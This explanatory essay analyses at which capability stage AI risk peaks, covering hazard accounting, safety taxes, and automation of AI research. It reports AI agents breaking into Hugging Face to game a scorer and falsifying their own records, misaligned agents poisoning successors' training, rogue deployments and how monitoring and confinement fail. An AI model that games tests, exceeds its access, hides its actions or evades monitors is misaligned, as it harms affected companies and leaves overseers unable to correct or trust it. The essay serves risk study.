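# When AI Risk Peaks: How Automated AI Research Could Shift the Most Dangerous Stage of AI Development

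## What it means for risk to peak at a level of capability

Companies that develop advanced AI increasingly rely on AI systems to do the research. How dangerous the results will be depends on both capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause serious harm, for instance by shaping their goals, inspecting their internal workings or testing them before release. Automation may accelerate both, though not necessarily equally, and the balance may shift as the systems improve. Risk peaks at the stage of this process when a catastrophe is most likely. Most writers on the subject have in mind an irreversible loss of human control to "misaligned" AI systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended. Extreme misuse, such as an AI-assisted seizure of power, also counts as a catastrophe.

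Researchers disagree widely about when AI risk will peak. Some see the greatest danger in the first systems that match human researchers, others in the burst of progress that may follow, and others in the period after AI has far surpassed people. A few doubt that there is a sharp peak. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "when", which can refer to a date or to a level of capability. The difference hardly matters while AI improves at a steady rate. But if progress accelerates sharply, AI may change more in one month than in the previous two years, and a phrase like "late in the process" no longer has a clear meaning.

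### Stages of capability

Early human-level AI can do most of the work of skilled professionals, including AI researchers, but does not clearly surpass the best of them. The systems of 2026 come close to this in some areas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that by August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of research and development work at the developer Anthropic with only high-level human supervision. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

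Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. "Mild" and "strong" describe how far it surpasses them, though there is no agreed line between the two. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, sets a higher bar for superintelligence, requiring the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. A system that only slightly surpasses top experts is mildly superintelligent, while one that clears this higher bar by a wide margin is strongly superintelligent.

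The takeoff period runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It therefore begins around early human-level AI and ends about where mild superintelligence begins. Both end points come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026. As a worked example, the group supposes that the period lasts 1.5 years at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Its forecasters are very unsure of the length. In December 2025 one of them, Eli Lifland, estimated the time for a longer span, from automated coding to the group's more demanding version of superintelligence. He gave a 30 percent chance that it would take less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three.

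These stages are a simplification. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI system can be superhuman at mathematics or hacking well before it is superhuman in general. Two systems at the same overall "level" may therefore pose quite different dangers.

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, with years of advances compressed into months or less. Developers can run many fast copies of a better AI system, which enlarges their effective research workforce, and that workforce then builds still better systems. A leading developer today employs thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at roughly today's running costs, a single developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Software improvements could drive this loop without new hardware,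 since a developer can use a better system almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The loop also faces friction, because ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single large training run can take three months or more. Whether the loop would outpace this friction is an open empirical question.

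### Hazard, and two ways it builds up

A hazard is the chance, per unit of time or per step in capability, that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Hazards are easy to add because each one assumes no earlier catastrophe. A hazard of 0.01 a month for twelve months gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if no catastrophe has happened by then.

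In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which come from being in a certain condition, from step risks, which come from moving into a new one. Asteroid strikes are the usual example of a state risk. As *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains, an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is another year in which to be hit. A step risk comes from the transition itself, and a longer transition does not generally make it larger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classifies the creation of superintelligence as a step risk. Total risk jumps when the system appears and then probably stops rising, since either the catastrophe has occurred or the superintelligence can prevent later ones. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on the book, Bostrom judged the risks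 of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of creating superintelligence.

Finding where risk peaks requires dividing AI development into more than one step. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) applies the distinction between state hazard and step hazard within the takeoff period. State hazard is the danger from having systems of a given capability in use. It builds up with each month spent at that level, because the longer a deployed system runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger from moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each gain in capability. If developers cross the same range of capability at half the speed, they double the months of state hazard but leave step hazard unchanged. If they stop altogether, there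 is no step hazard during the pause, but state hazard continues.

Gan's accounting turns this into a sum over capability levels. Write F for capability, h(F) for the state hazard per month at that capability, k(F) for the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and t′(F) for the time spent per unit of capability. Leaving aside any protection from safety research, the cumulative hazard H is

H = ∫ h(F) · t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

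Speed appears only in the first term. Under the formula, a slower path is more dangerous if the extra time produces no useful safety research. Slowing down helps when the extra time lowers h and k at later levels.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the same argument about technology in general in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Civilisation passes through every level once, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, and total risk is lower or at least no higher. Their model also gives a general reason to expect a peak. Long-run survival has a positive probability only if cumulative hazard stays finite, which requires, roughly, that hazard eventually falls towards zero. So anyone who thinks that hazard is rising now and that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely must believe that hazard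 will eventually fall. The argument doesn't establish at what level of technology hazard would start to fall, or that it will fall at all.

The case for speed also depends on safety speeding up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the product of a technology level that makes it worse and a safety factor that improves over time regardless of technology. If technology speeds up enough while the safety factor improves on its old schedule, the cumulative hazard goes from finite to infinite, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. Automated AI research could produce this kind of imbalance if it accelerated capability work but not safety work.

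In the simplest version of step hazard, each new system carries a fixed danger, like one pull in Russian roulette, so only the number of steps counts. But haste may well make each step more dangerous, for example by cutting testing short, and then speed matters too. Bostrom has since rejected the roulette comparison for superintelligence as a whole. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. It argues that, from the standpoint of people now alive, the best course is often to move quickly to human-level capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. That advice makes sense only if a month of waiting is worth more at one level of capability than at another.

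### Level, month and point of no return

"When is the danger greatest?" can mean at least three things, and a person can answer each differently without contradiction.

A peak in risk can mean the level of capability at which hazard is highest, or the months in which it is highest. A safety researcher needs to know the level when choosing which kind of system to prepare for, while the months matter more to a government deciding when to have its emergency powers ready. The most dangerous level may not arrive in the most dangerous month, because levels do not arrive at even intervals. Suppose developers make one difficult advance, with a step hazard of 0.08, in an otherwise quiet month. A year later, they make five smaller advances in a single month, each with a step hazard of 0.03. The first advance is the most dangerous of the six, but the later month is more dangerous because its step hazards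 total 0.15.

State hazard causes a similar confusion. Suppose developers spend two years at a level with a hazard of 0.002 a month, then one month at a stronger level with ten times that hazard. The stronger level is far more dangerous to be at, but it adds only 0.02 to the cumulative hazard, while the weaker level adds 0.048. Someone who says that "most of the risk" lies with weaker systems may mean the total, while someone who disagrees may mean the monthly rate.

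An overall risk figure for the takeoff period doesn't answer either question. The AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent risk over 18 months works out to an average hazard of about 0.077 a month, but the group notes that the early stages might be less risky than the later ones, so it would set the maximum permitted monthly risk above the average.

In the remaining sense, risk peaks when the outcome is fixed, which may be well before any visible harm. An AI system that does AI research helps make its successor. If it is misaligned, it might "poison" the development of the next generation, as Chan and colleagues put it, for instance by slipping its own goals into the training process. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a misaligned system named Agent-4 appears to comply with its developers while it prepares to shape Agent-5. If humans in a scenario like this lost control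 a year later, to Agent-5 or a later system, the harm would occur at the stronger system's level of capability, but risk in this sense would have peaked at the level of the weaker system that did the tampering, because that was when anyone could last have prevented the catastrophe.

This second way of counting already influences policy proposals. The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The group sees one advantage as delaying the point at which AI systems can sabotage research and align the next model to themselves.

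Outcomes can also be fixed for the better. Gan counts hazard only up to the end of the takeoff period, assuming that the danger ends there, for example because AI that dominates top experts and is still under control can help align its successors. This is a strong assumption, and someone who rejects it can accept every number for the takeoff period and still think the greatest danger comes later. Gan also defines catastrophe as the irreversible loss of control, not the deaths or dispossession that might follow, so the model places it near the point where the outcome is fixed. For the same sequence of events, an estimate that counts deaths would place the catastrophe later and at a higher level of capability.

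### The safety tax as a function of capability

Hazard measures the danger that remains after whatever safety work people have done. A dangerous stage can also be described by how much safety work it requires. This is usually called the alignment tax or safety tax, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned rather than unaligned. The entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses, which are getting the tax paid, through persuasion or coordination between developers, and reducing it. From here on, "safety tax" means the spending on safety needed to keep risk acceptable, as a proportion of the spending on capability.

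Expressing the safety tax as a single percentage suggests that it is constant, which conflicts with the equally common idea that somebody might "solve" alignment permanently. Owen Cotton-Barratt reconciled the two in *Safety tax functions* (October 2024) by letting the tax vary with capability. The essay begins by distinguishing two kinds of technical problem. Some have a solution that, once found, takes almost no effort to keep applying. Error-correcting codes deal with noisy signals in this way, and fire-resistant materials work even for buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind. Other problems grow with the technology. Computer security, for example, is never finished, because each advance in computing infrastructure gives attackers new openings.

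Let C be the capability of a technology and S the level of safety it needs at that capability. For a problem with a lasting solution, S rises until the solution arrives and then stays flat. For an ongoing problem, S keeps rising. To compare S with C, Cotton-Barratt measures both by their inputs, such as money or months of researchers' time, so a tax of 10 percent means that total investment in safety is a tenth of total investment in capability. If a problem needs 5 units of safety investment by the time capability investment reaches 100, and none after that, its tax falls from 5 percent at that point to 0.5 percent when capability investment reaches 1,000. An ongoing problem might keep the tax at 5 percent permanently or raise it. Most real problems mix the two types. Error-correcting codes permanently reduce efficiency by a small amount, and computer security is an ongoing problem even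 though a particular vulnerability often has a clean fix.

Cotton-Barratt lists four properties that make a curve hard to manage, in a guessed order of importance. The first is the height of the peak. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to bear, but one that at some point requires a thousand times as much safety work as capability work would call for very serious coordination. The second is how suddenly the peak arrives, and the third is how long it lasts, since people may tolerate a large burden if it is a one-off. The fourth is the long-run level, which matters because competition will eventually have time to erode any safety measure that costs money.

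Suddenness deserves more attention than its second place suggests, because the tax compares total spending on safety with total spending on capability. Suppose a developer has spent 100 units on capability and 5 on safety, and the next 10 units of capability raise the required tax from 5 to 20 percent. Total safety spending must then reach 22 units, so the developer has to spend 17 more on safety while spending 10 on capability. Most of the new work is therefore safety work, even though a 20 percent tax still looks moderate. Cotton-Barratt adds that if capability comes in large jumps, nearly all work may need to go to safety for a while after each jump.

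The safety tax is likely to be highest somewhere between a technology's powerless early stage and its maturity. A powerless technology needs hardly any safety work, so the tax starts low. At technological maturity, nothing important is left to discover about building better systems or making them safe, so the tax settles at the cost of running the finished technology safely. At some point before maturity, people must pay both for safety measures and for the research that will make those measures cheap or effective.

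Cotton-Barratt allows two exceptions: a technology may pass through several regimes, each with its own peak, or there may be no peak above the long-run level. The second is most plausible if people finish the safety research before the efficiency research. Even where neither exception applies, the conclusion is only that risk peaks somewhere before technological maturity. Maturity could lie far beyond the first strong superintelligence, so this is compatible with a peak at any stage defined above. Placing the peak more precisely requires further claims about AI in particular.

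Safety is also a matter of degree. Cotton-Barratt imagines a family of contours rather than one curve. Each contour shows the safety investment needed to keep risk within some tolerance. When people understand a problem well, the contours lie close together, because a little redundancy takes risk from moderate to tiny. For AI they may lie far apart, since nobody knows how hard the problem is, and a tax of 10 percent might be ample or nearly useless. The contour that passes through a given level of capability and safety spending gives the risk at that point.

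The tax and the hazard can therefore peak at different stages. A stage that requires a huge investment may pass without disaster if developers make the investment, while a stage that requires a small one may be the deadliest if nobody takes the danger seriously enough to invest. Reports that "risk peaks" at some level often leave unclear whether the tax or the hazard peaks there, and claims about the hazard always include a forecast of how people will behave.

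The framework has limits that its author acknowledges. Capability and safety are not single quantities, and safety work on one type of AI may be of little use if another type replaces it. Some safety research can begin only once systems reach a certain capability, and some takes time that extra funding cannot shorten, so work done late may not substitute for work done early. The most advanced developer may need to meet a higher standard than everyone else. The safety tax also need not apply equally to everything an AI system does. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?*, a forum post from June 2026, proposes using expensive, specially safe systems only for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. Developers could then use a costly safety method on those tasks without raising their average costs much, provided they can identify the tasks in advance.

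### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how risk from the same technology can peak at different levels of capability. Safety knowledge, the accumulated results of safety research, lowers the hazard of later systems. The example has three successive levels of capability, with one-off step hazards of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.4 before any safety work. Each month of safety research multiplies all hazards still to come by e^(−0.086), cutting them by about 8 percent. The monthly rate comes from Gan's calibrated model (0.086116 before rounding), but the levels, hazards and dates are made up, and the example is not a forecast.

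In case (a) progress is slow and the levels arrive at months 12, 24 and 36. In case (b) AI automates capability research soon after the first level, and the levels arrive at months 12, 15 and 16 while safety research continues at its old speed. In case (c) the levels arrive in the same months as in (b), but safety research runs ten times as fast after month 12. Safety researchers have then done the equivalent of 42 months of work at the old speed by month 15, and 52 by month 16.

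| Case | First level | Second level | Third level | Chance of catastrophe across all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 46% |
| (a) Slow progress | 0.0071 | 0.0253 | 0.0180 | 4.9% |
| (b) Fast capability research only | 0.0071 | 0.0550 | 0.1008 | 15.0% |
| (c) Fast capability and safety research | 0.0071 | 0.0054 | 0.0045 | 1.7% |

Risk is highest at the middle level in (a), the last level in (b) and the first level in (c), although the three systems are equally dangerous "by nature" in every case. In calendar time, nearly all the risk in (b) falls in months 15 and 16.

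Hazard rises from one level to the next when the safety research done in between is too little to offset the added danger. Before any safety work, the second level is ten times as dangerous as the first, and safety research at the ordinary pace needs 26.7 months to reduce hazard tenfold. The third level is twice as dangerous as the second, and halving hazard takes 8.0 months. In (a) each gap between levels lasts 12 months, which is too short for the first jump but long enough for the second, so hazard rises and then falls. In (b) the gaps are 3 months and 1 month, both too short, so hazard rises each time. In (c) the gaps are the same as in (b), but safety research is ten times as fast, so 30 and 10 months' worth of work gets done, just enough to offset each jump.

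The margin in (c) is thin. With the dates of (b), the first level is the worst only if safety research runs at least 8.9 times as fast as before. Between 8.0 and 8.9 times, the second level is the worst, and below 8.0 the third is. Even if safety research ran five times as fast, which would be an extraordinary achievement, the danger would still rise from each level to the next.

Case (c) also assumes that safety knowledge from weaker systems works equally well on stronger ones. If it instead protects less at the second and third levels, so that the exponent is half as large there, the hazards become 0.0071, 0.0328 and 0.0426. The last level is again the most dangerous, even with research at ten times its old speed.

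## The view that early human-level systems are the most dangerous

In the invented example above, the first level was the most dangerous only if safety research sped up about ninefold. The usual argument for an early peak is instead that AI companies may lose the ability to correct their mistakes at about the time they hand AI research to agents of roughly human ability. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. As in the *AI 2027* scenario, misaligned agents could then shape their successors, and the harm might appear only later.

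### Handing over the research

Handoff is the gradual delegation of AI research, including reviewing it and making decisions about it, to AI agents inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides handoff into three components, which are progressing at different speeds.

AI companies have gone furthest in delegating the research work itself. Agents write research code, prepare training data and supply the reward signals used to train models. Anthropic's models now write more than 90 percent of the code the company adopts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues report that the figure had risen to 5.7 by November.

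Review comes next, as agents take over checking other agents' work. Decision-making is the least advanced component. It covers choosing research directions and approving steps that are hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a model release. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development, but that no system can yet design its own successor unaided.

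Companies have a strong incentive to keep automating, because a process runs only as fast as its slowest stage. If agents do nine tenths of a project almost instantly and people do the rest at the old speed, the project takes about a tenth of its original time. If agents then take over half of the remaining human work, it takes about a twentieth. Removing the last human checks therefore gives the largest speedup. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

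Agents also need wide permissions to do this work. To debug a training run, an agent has to read and change code and use the company's computing clusters, much as an employee would. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. A misaligned agent in this position would be an insider, with access that an outside attacker would first have to gain.

### How much of the work people check

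Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01 percent of what agents do inside the companies. For Anthropic, they calculate that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Staff read about 50 of these, or at most 0.0001 percent. For OpenAI, they infer a share of 0.001 to 0.01 percent from the company's description of its monitoring in March 2026.

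*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report from a cybersecurity perspective, supports the figure of 50 and explains that a second automated stage first filters out false alarms. The percentages are less certain because Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of transcripts, the flagging rate covers only its most-used internal platform, and Apollo inferred OpenAI's share.

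The percentages also understate how much people oversee the agents, because they count only dedicated safety review. Researchers see the results of the work they assign, and they often step in. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But a researcher who is steering an agent towards a working experiment isn't looking for sabotage, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86 percent of the time, though some would presumably have chosen it anyway.

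Having people review even a tiny share of transcripts could be enough if the monitors reliably picked out the right ones. Whether it is enough depends on the proportion of serious problems that both the monitors and the people miss, which no company has published. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting known flaws in agents' work, much as American airport security adds images of fake weapons to screeners' displays. In February and March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has patched.

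An incident could also overwhelm human reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reading 50 transcripts a week, they would need 100 weeks to finish. A company would surely work faster in an emergency, but the agents could keep acting in the meantime. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours.

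### The misalignment cycle

Apollo calls the central danger the "misalignment cycle". It begins when a company gives research work to an agent it doesn't know is misaligned. This starting point is realistic because standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model Anthropic had deliberately trained to be misaligned, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

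The agent then influences its successor. It might corrupt the training data, plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, quietly do poor safety research, or tamper with the tests that would expose the problem. The company sees good results and puts the successor to work on the next generation. The successor is more capable and better at concealment, while the people supervising it understand less of what it does. If agents also come to approve training runs and deployments, nobody outside the cycle is left to interrupt it.

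Anthropic treats several of these steps as real threats. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the eight pathways to disaster that the company's August report covers. They include poisoning the training data of future models and hiding weaknesses in code to help future misaligned ones. In February 2026 Anthropic judged it at least plausible that misaligned models about as capable as its own research scientists, used inside a company, could do damage on the scale of the worst risks it worries about. Its reason was that the company would probably give such models major technical work with very little oversight. That puts the threshold for such damage at early human-level AI, well short of superintelligence.

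Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risk doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Each cycle could take months, at the ordinary pace of model development, and still leave people with less control than before. However, they don't claim that the danger is greatest at this stage. They expect explosive progress to increase it sharply, because people would have less time to notice and respond. Their argument therefore supports an early peak mainly if "peak" means the time when the outcome is fixed rather than when the harm appears.

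### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems. Two METR staff members and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Their analysis mostly covers July 7 to 13.

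OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but some had tasks they could not complete as instructed, and about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, divided up the work and pressed one another to take risks for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90 percent joined quickly, although many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

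They were apparently trying to cheat on the test. The agents already had a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how answers were obtained, so the effort could not have improved their scores. At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied were interested in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent managed it in small trials. In the cases that METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warns that it may have missed errors or more subtle falsification.

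The damage was limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials to the company's messaging platform. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

OpenAI was slow to detect what the agents were doing. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. The agents rebuilt the message board on July 8. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, after Hugging Face had cut off the attackers and announced the intrusion. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates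 that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, accepts that the incident did minimal economic damage and hurt nobody, but he thinks a repeat could be far worse. As of September 2026, he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation, and the forecast depends on capability rising quickly while misalignment stays about as bad as it was in July. It also concerns systems somewhat stronger than the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Damage on that scale would be a disaster, but people could recover from it, so it would not by itself be an irreversible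 loss of control.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, judges in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to maintain a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. These agents could recruit newer models, make them serve the group's interests and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more work, the group might come to control the development of all its later systems, and governments and armed forces might by then depend on those systems. Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the rogue deployment, and the takeover would come later, with stronger systems. Some readers doubted that AI would have any practical means of taking over within six months,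 which she does not predict.

### Misuse before defences exist

A second argument for an early peak is that people might misuse these systems before defences are ready. A weak model adds little to what an attacker can already do. Once a model can help make, say, a biological weapon, everyone with access to it may gain that ability, while defences may take years to build. The same model would be less dangerous once those defences existed.

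Chan and colleagues explain why defences may lag. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Controls on who can use a dangerous ability may also be immature. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 outside contractors had access to Anthropic's models without the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons. The setting responsible also turned off logging, so the company could find suspicious exchanges only by going back to the raw transcripts. This is not evidence that anyone used the access for an attack.

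OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the hacking abilities of its July agents soon, and warns that people may deliberately use them for attacks. The argument for an early peak is weaker for hacking. Chan and colleagues point out that defenders can use AI to find and fix software flaws at the same speed, so attack and defence may stay roughly level.

### Whether failures at this level can be contained

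The main reply is that early human-level systems are too weak to take control, so companies can contain their failures and learn from them. METR's earlier work supports much of this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR also found that they could not directly take over, and lacked the judgement and reliability to sustain such a deployment against a serious investigation.

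Anthropic has reached similar conclusions about its own models. In April it called the overall risk from misalignment very low, though higher than for earlier models, and in August it raised the rating to low. According to Zvi, one of its main reasons for rating the risk this low is that the models are poor at hiding their intentions. A model that planned serious sabotage would have to reason about it at length, and monitors would probably catch it at least once.

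The July break-in fits this view. The agents left an enormous written record, interfered with one another and sometimes crashed their own runs. Some refused to take part. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. When staff finally understood what was happening, they began shutting down the evaluations.

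But the agents were not trying to hide from people, and OpenAI still took eleven days to notice. Its success in stopping them is weak evidence of how it would fare against agents that were trying to hide. Anthropic had a similar lapse. Zvi points out that its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and hacked real websites in three cases, before a review prompted by the events at OpenAI uncovered this. Selection is also a problem, because people learn about failures that are noisy enough to notice, so a record full of contained failures can't establish that there were no quiet ones.

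An agent's weakness offers little protection against the misalignment cycle in particular, because the agent can corrupt training data without overpowering anyone. But to pass on its goals, it would have to instil them reliably in a new model, which even AI companies with full control of the training process can't yet do. Cruder sabotage, such as weakening a successor's safety training, would be easier. None of the agents in the July incident is known to have tried either. The closest thing to it was an accident. OpenAI found that during one training run its models increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and that the training reinforced this behaviour, which may have contributed to the break-in. The company was able to lock the resulting model away.

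That remedy works only while people decide which models to keep. Pistillo and colleagues write that companies expect handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI has published a more modest goal of building an automated researcher by March 2028 that can work under human supervision. If companies give up the final decisions while their agents are still at roughly human level, an undetected flaw could become permanent. Companies that keep those decisions for longer can still discard a corrupted model, so the point of no return moves to more capable systems.

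## The view that danger peaks during an intelligence explosion

A company can discard a corrupted model only while the model is too weak to prevent it. Models may become strong enough to prevent it somewhere above human level, and an intelligence explosion could carry AI past that point within months. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who introduced the idea of a safety tax that varies with capability, argued in October 2024 that the tax for AI is highest when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He wasn't very confident of this, and offered it partly to give others a definite claim to disagree with.

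### Why the danger would rise

In Cotton-Barratt's view, AI systems about as good as people at research and strategic planning have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build power of their own. They might work through criminal gangs, but would compete with criminals who use AI for their own ends. Setting up a secret AI laboratory would take enormous computing power and a large hidden organisation. A misaligned system could instead stay inside an existing AI company and steer its work, but the company controls the machines and can search for intruders. The system would have to keep an overwhelming advantage in information for as long as the company remained stronger.

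OpenAI's slow response to the July 2026 break-in makes this last defence look weaker than it did in 2024, though the company eventually stopped the agents.

Developers might not have that option with a superintelligent system. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes how developers could confine an AI they don't trust. They would keep it in a data centre with connections so slow that copying the model out would take decades, search everyone who enters or leaves, and have AIs from rival companies watch everything it does. Alexander thinks this can hold systems at the level of top human geniuses but not a superintelligence, so he favours halting between the two. He also expects alignment to get worse as systems become more capable, because they will act more independently and scheme more coherently. He thinks they will also have options unlike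 anything in their training and be clever enough to draw strange lessons from that training. If he is right, AI systems will become more inclined to escape control at about the time they become able to. Alexander offers arguments for this but no measurements.

Each new system may also differ more from the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation, if no other bottleneck emerged. Large training runs might still take three months, so a model trained at that point could reflect up to 30 months of progress at today's pace, and tests that worked on its predecessor would be a poor guide to it. Developers could avoid such jumps by improving the same model repeatedly, though nobody knows how far a model can be improved this way. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude, more bleakly, that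 alignment has to work on the first system strong enough to take over.

There would be little calendar time to adjust. In Gan's scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, computing power doubles every six months, and research with a given amount of computing power becomes ten times as fast by the end. If quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed of research, the first quarter of the capability gain takes 11.0 months, the second 4.1, the third 1.9 and the last 1.0. A three-month safety study would fit easily into the first quarter, but if researchers began it halfway through the capability gain, the takeoff period would end before they finished.

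Forecasters disagree about whether it will go this fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25 percent chance that AI will take less than a year to go from doing 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to being obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90 percent of fields, and a 50 percent chance that it will take less than four years. The case that danger peaks during an intelligence explosion is strongest if the transition takes less than four years.

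Finally, AI may automate capability research well before safety research. Cotton-Barratt expects automation to be most uneven midway through. Until AI is superhuman, people automate different fields at human speed, so no field gets very far ahead. Strong superintelligence could probably automate any field, and progress would then depend mostly on where people put their computing power. Between these stages, AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and mediocre at others.

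That unevenness could in principle favour safety, but Cotton-Barratt gives two reasons to expect the opposite. Capability has clearer measures of success, which make it easier to train AI to improve it. Good safety work may also require philosophical judgement about which directions are safer, while capability research probably does not. He adds that the period would be dangerous even if the odds of favouring safety or capability were equal, because capability could still get far ahead.

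### Why the danger could then fall

The view also requires danger to fall after the peak. Cotton-Barratt thinks there is surely some way to build a mind that does useful thinking safely. The first such designs may need expensive supervision, but further research should find designs that need less. By the time strong superintelligence is near, moderately superintelligent systems would have worked out much of the general theory of aligning and supervising smarter ones. Researchers today have to develop that theory while also trying to understand current systems, whereas their successors would only have to apply it to each new system. A new type of AI might make particular methods obsolete, though some of the experience of developing them would still be useful.

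Coordination might also become easier, because people would know more about which technical paths were dangerous and AI might help companies and governments negotiate. That would make it easier to impose a high safety tax if one were still necessary.

All this assumes that AI acquires the judgement that safety research needs. Cotton-Barratt means judgement about factual questions whose answers nobody can yet test, such as whether a planned system would do something its makers would regard as terrible if they understood it. He expects AI to become good at these questions before strong superintelligence, because the skill is useful in many jobs and developers can train it on problems whose answers they already know. He makes no such prediction for questions like the foundations of ethics.

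Others are less sure that the judgement will develop in time. One co-author of *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, accepts that making AI philosophically competent may be very difficult and may not happen by default. That remark was about a broader competence than Cotton-Barratt's argument requires. But the scenario relies on people having many years with roughly human-level AI to work on the problem, and an intelligence explosion would remove those years. If the judgement came late, the danger would stay high for longer, and the peak might come after moderate superintelligence.

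### Why the AI Futures Project worries most about late takeoff

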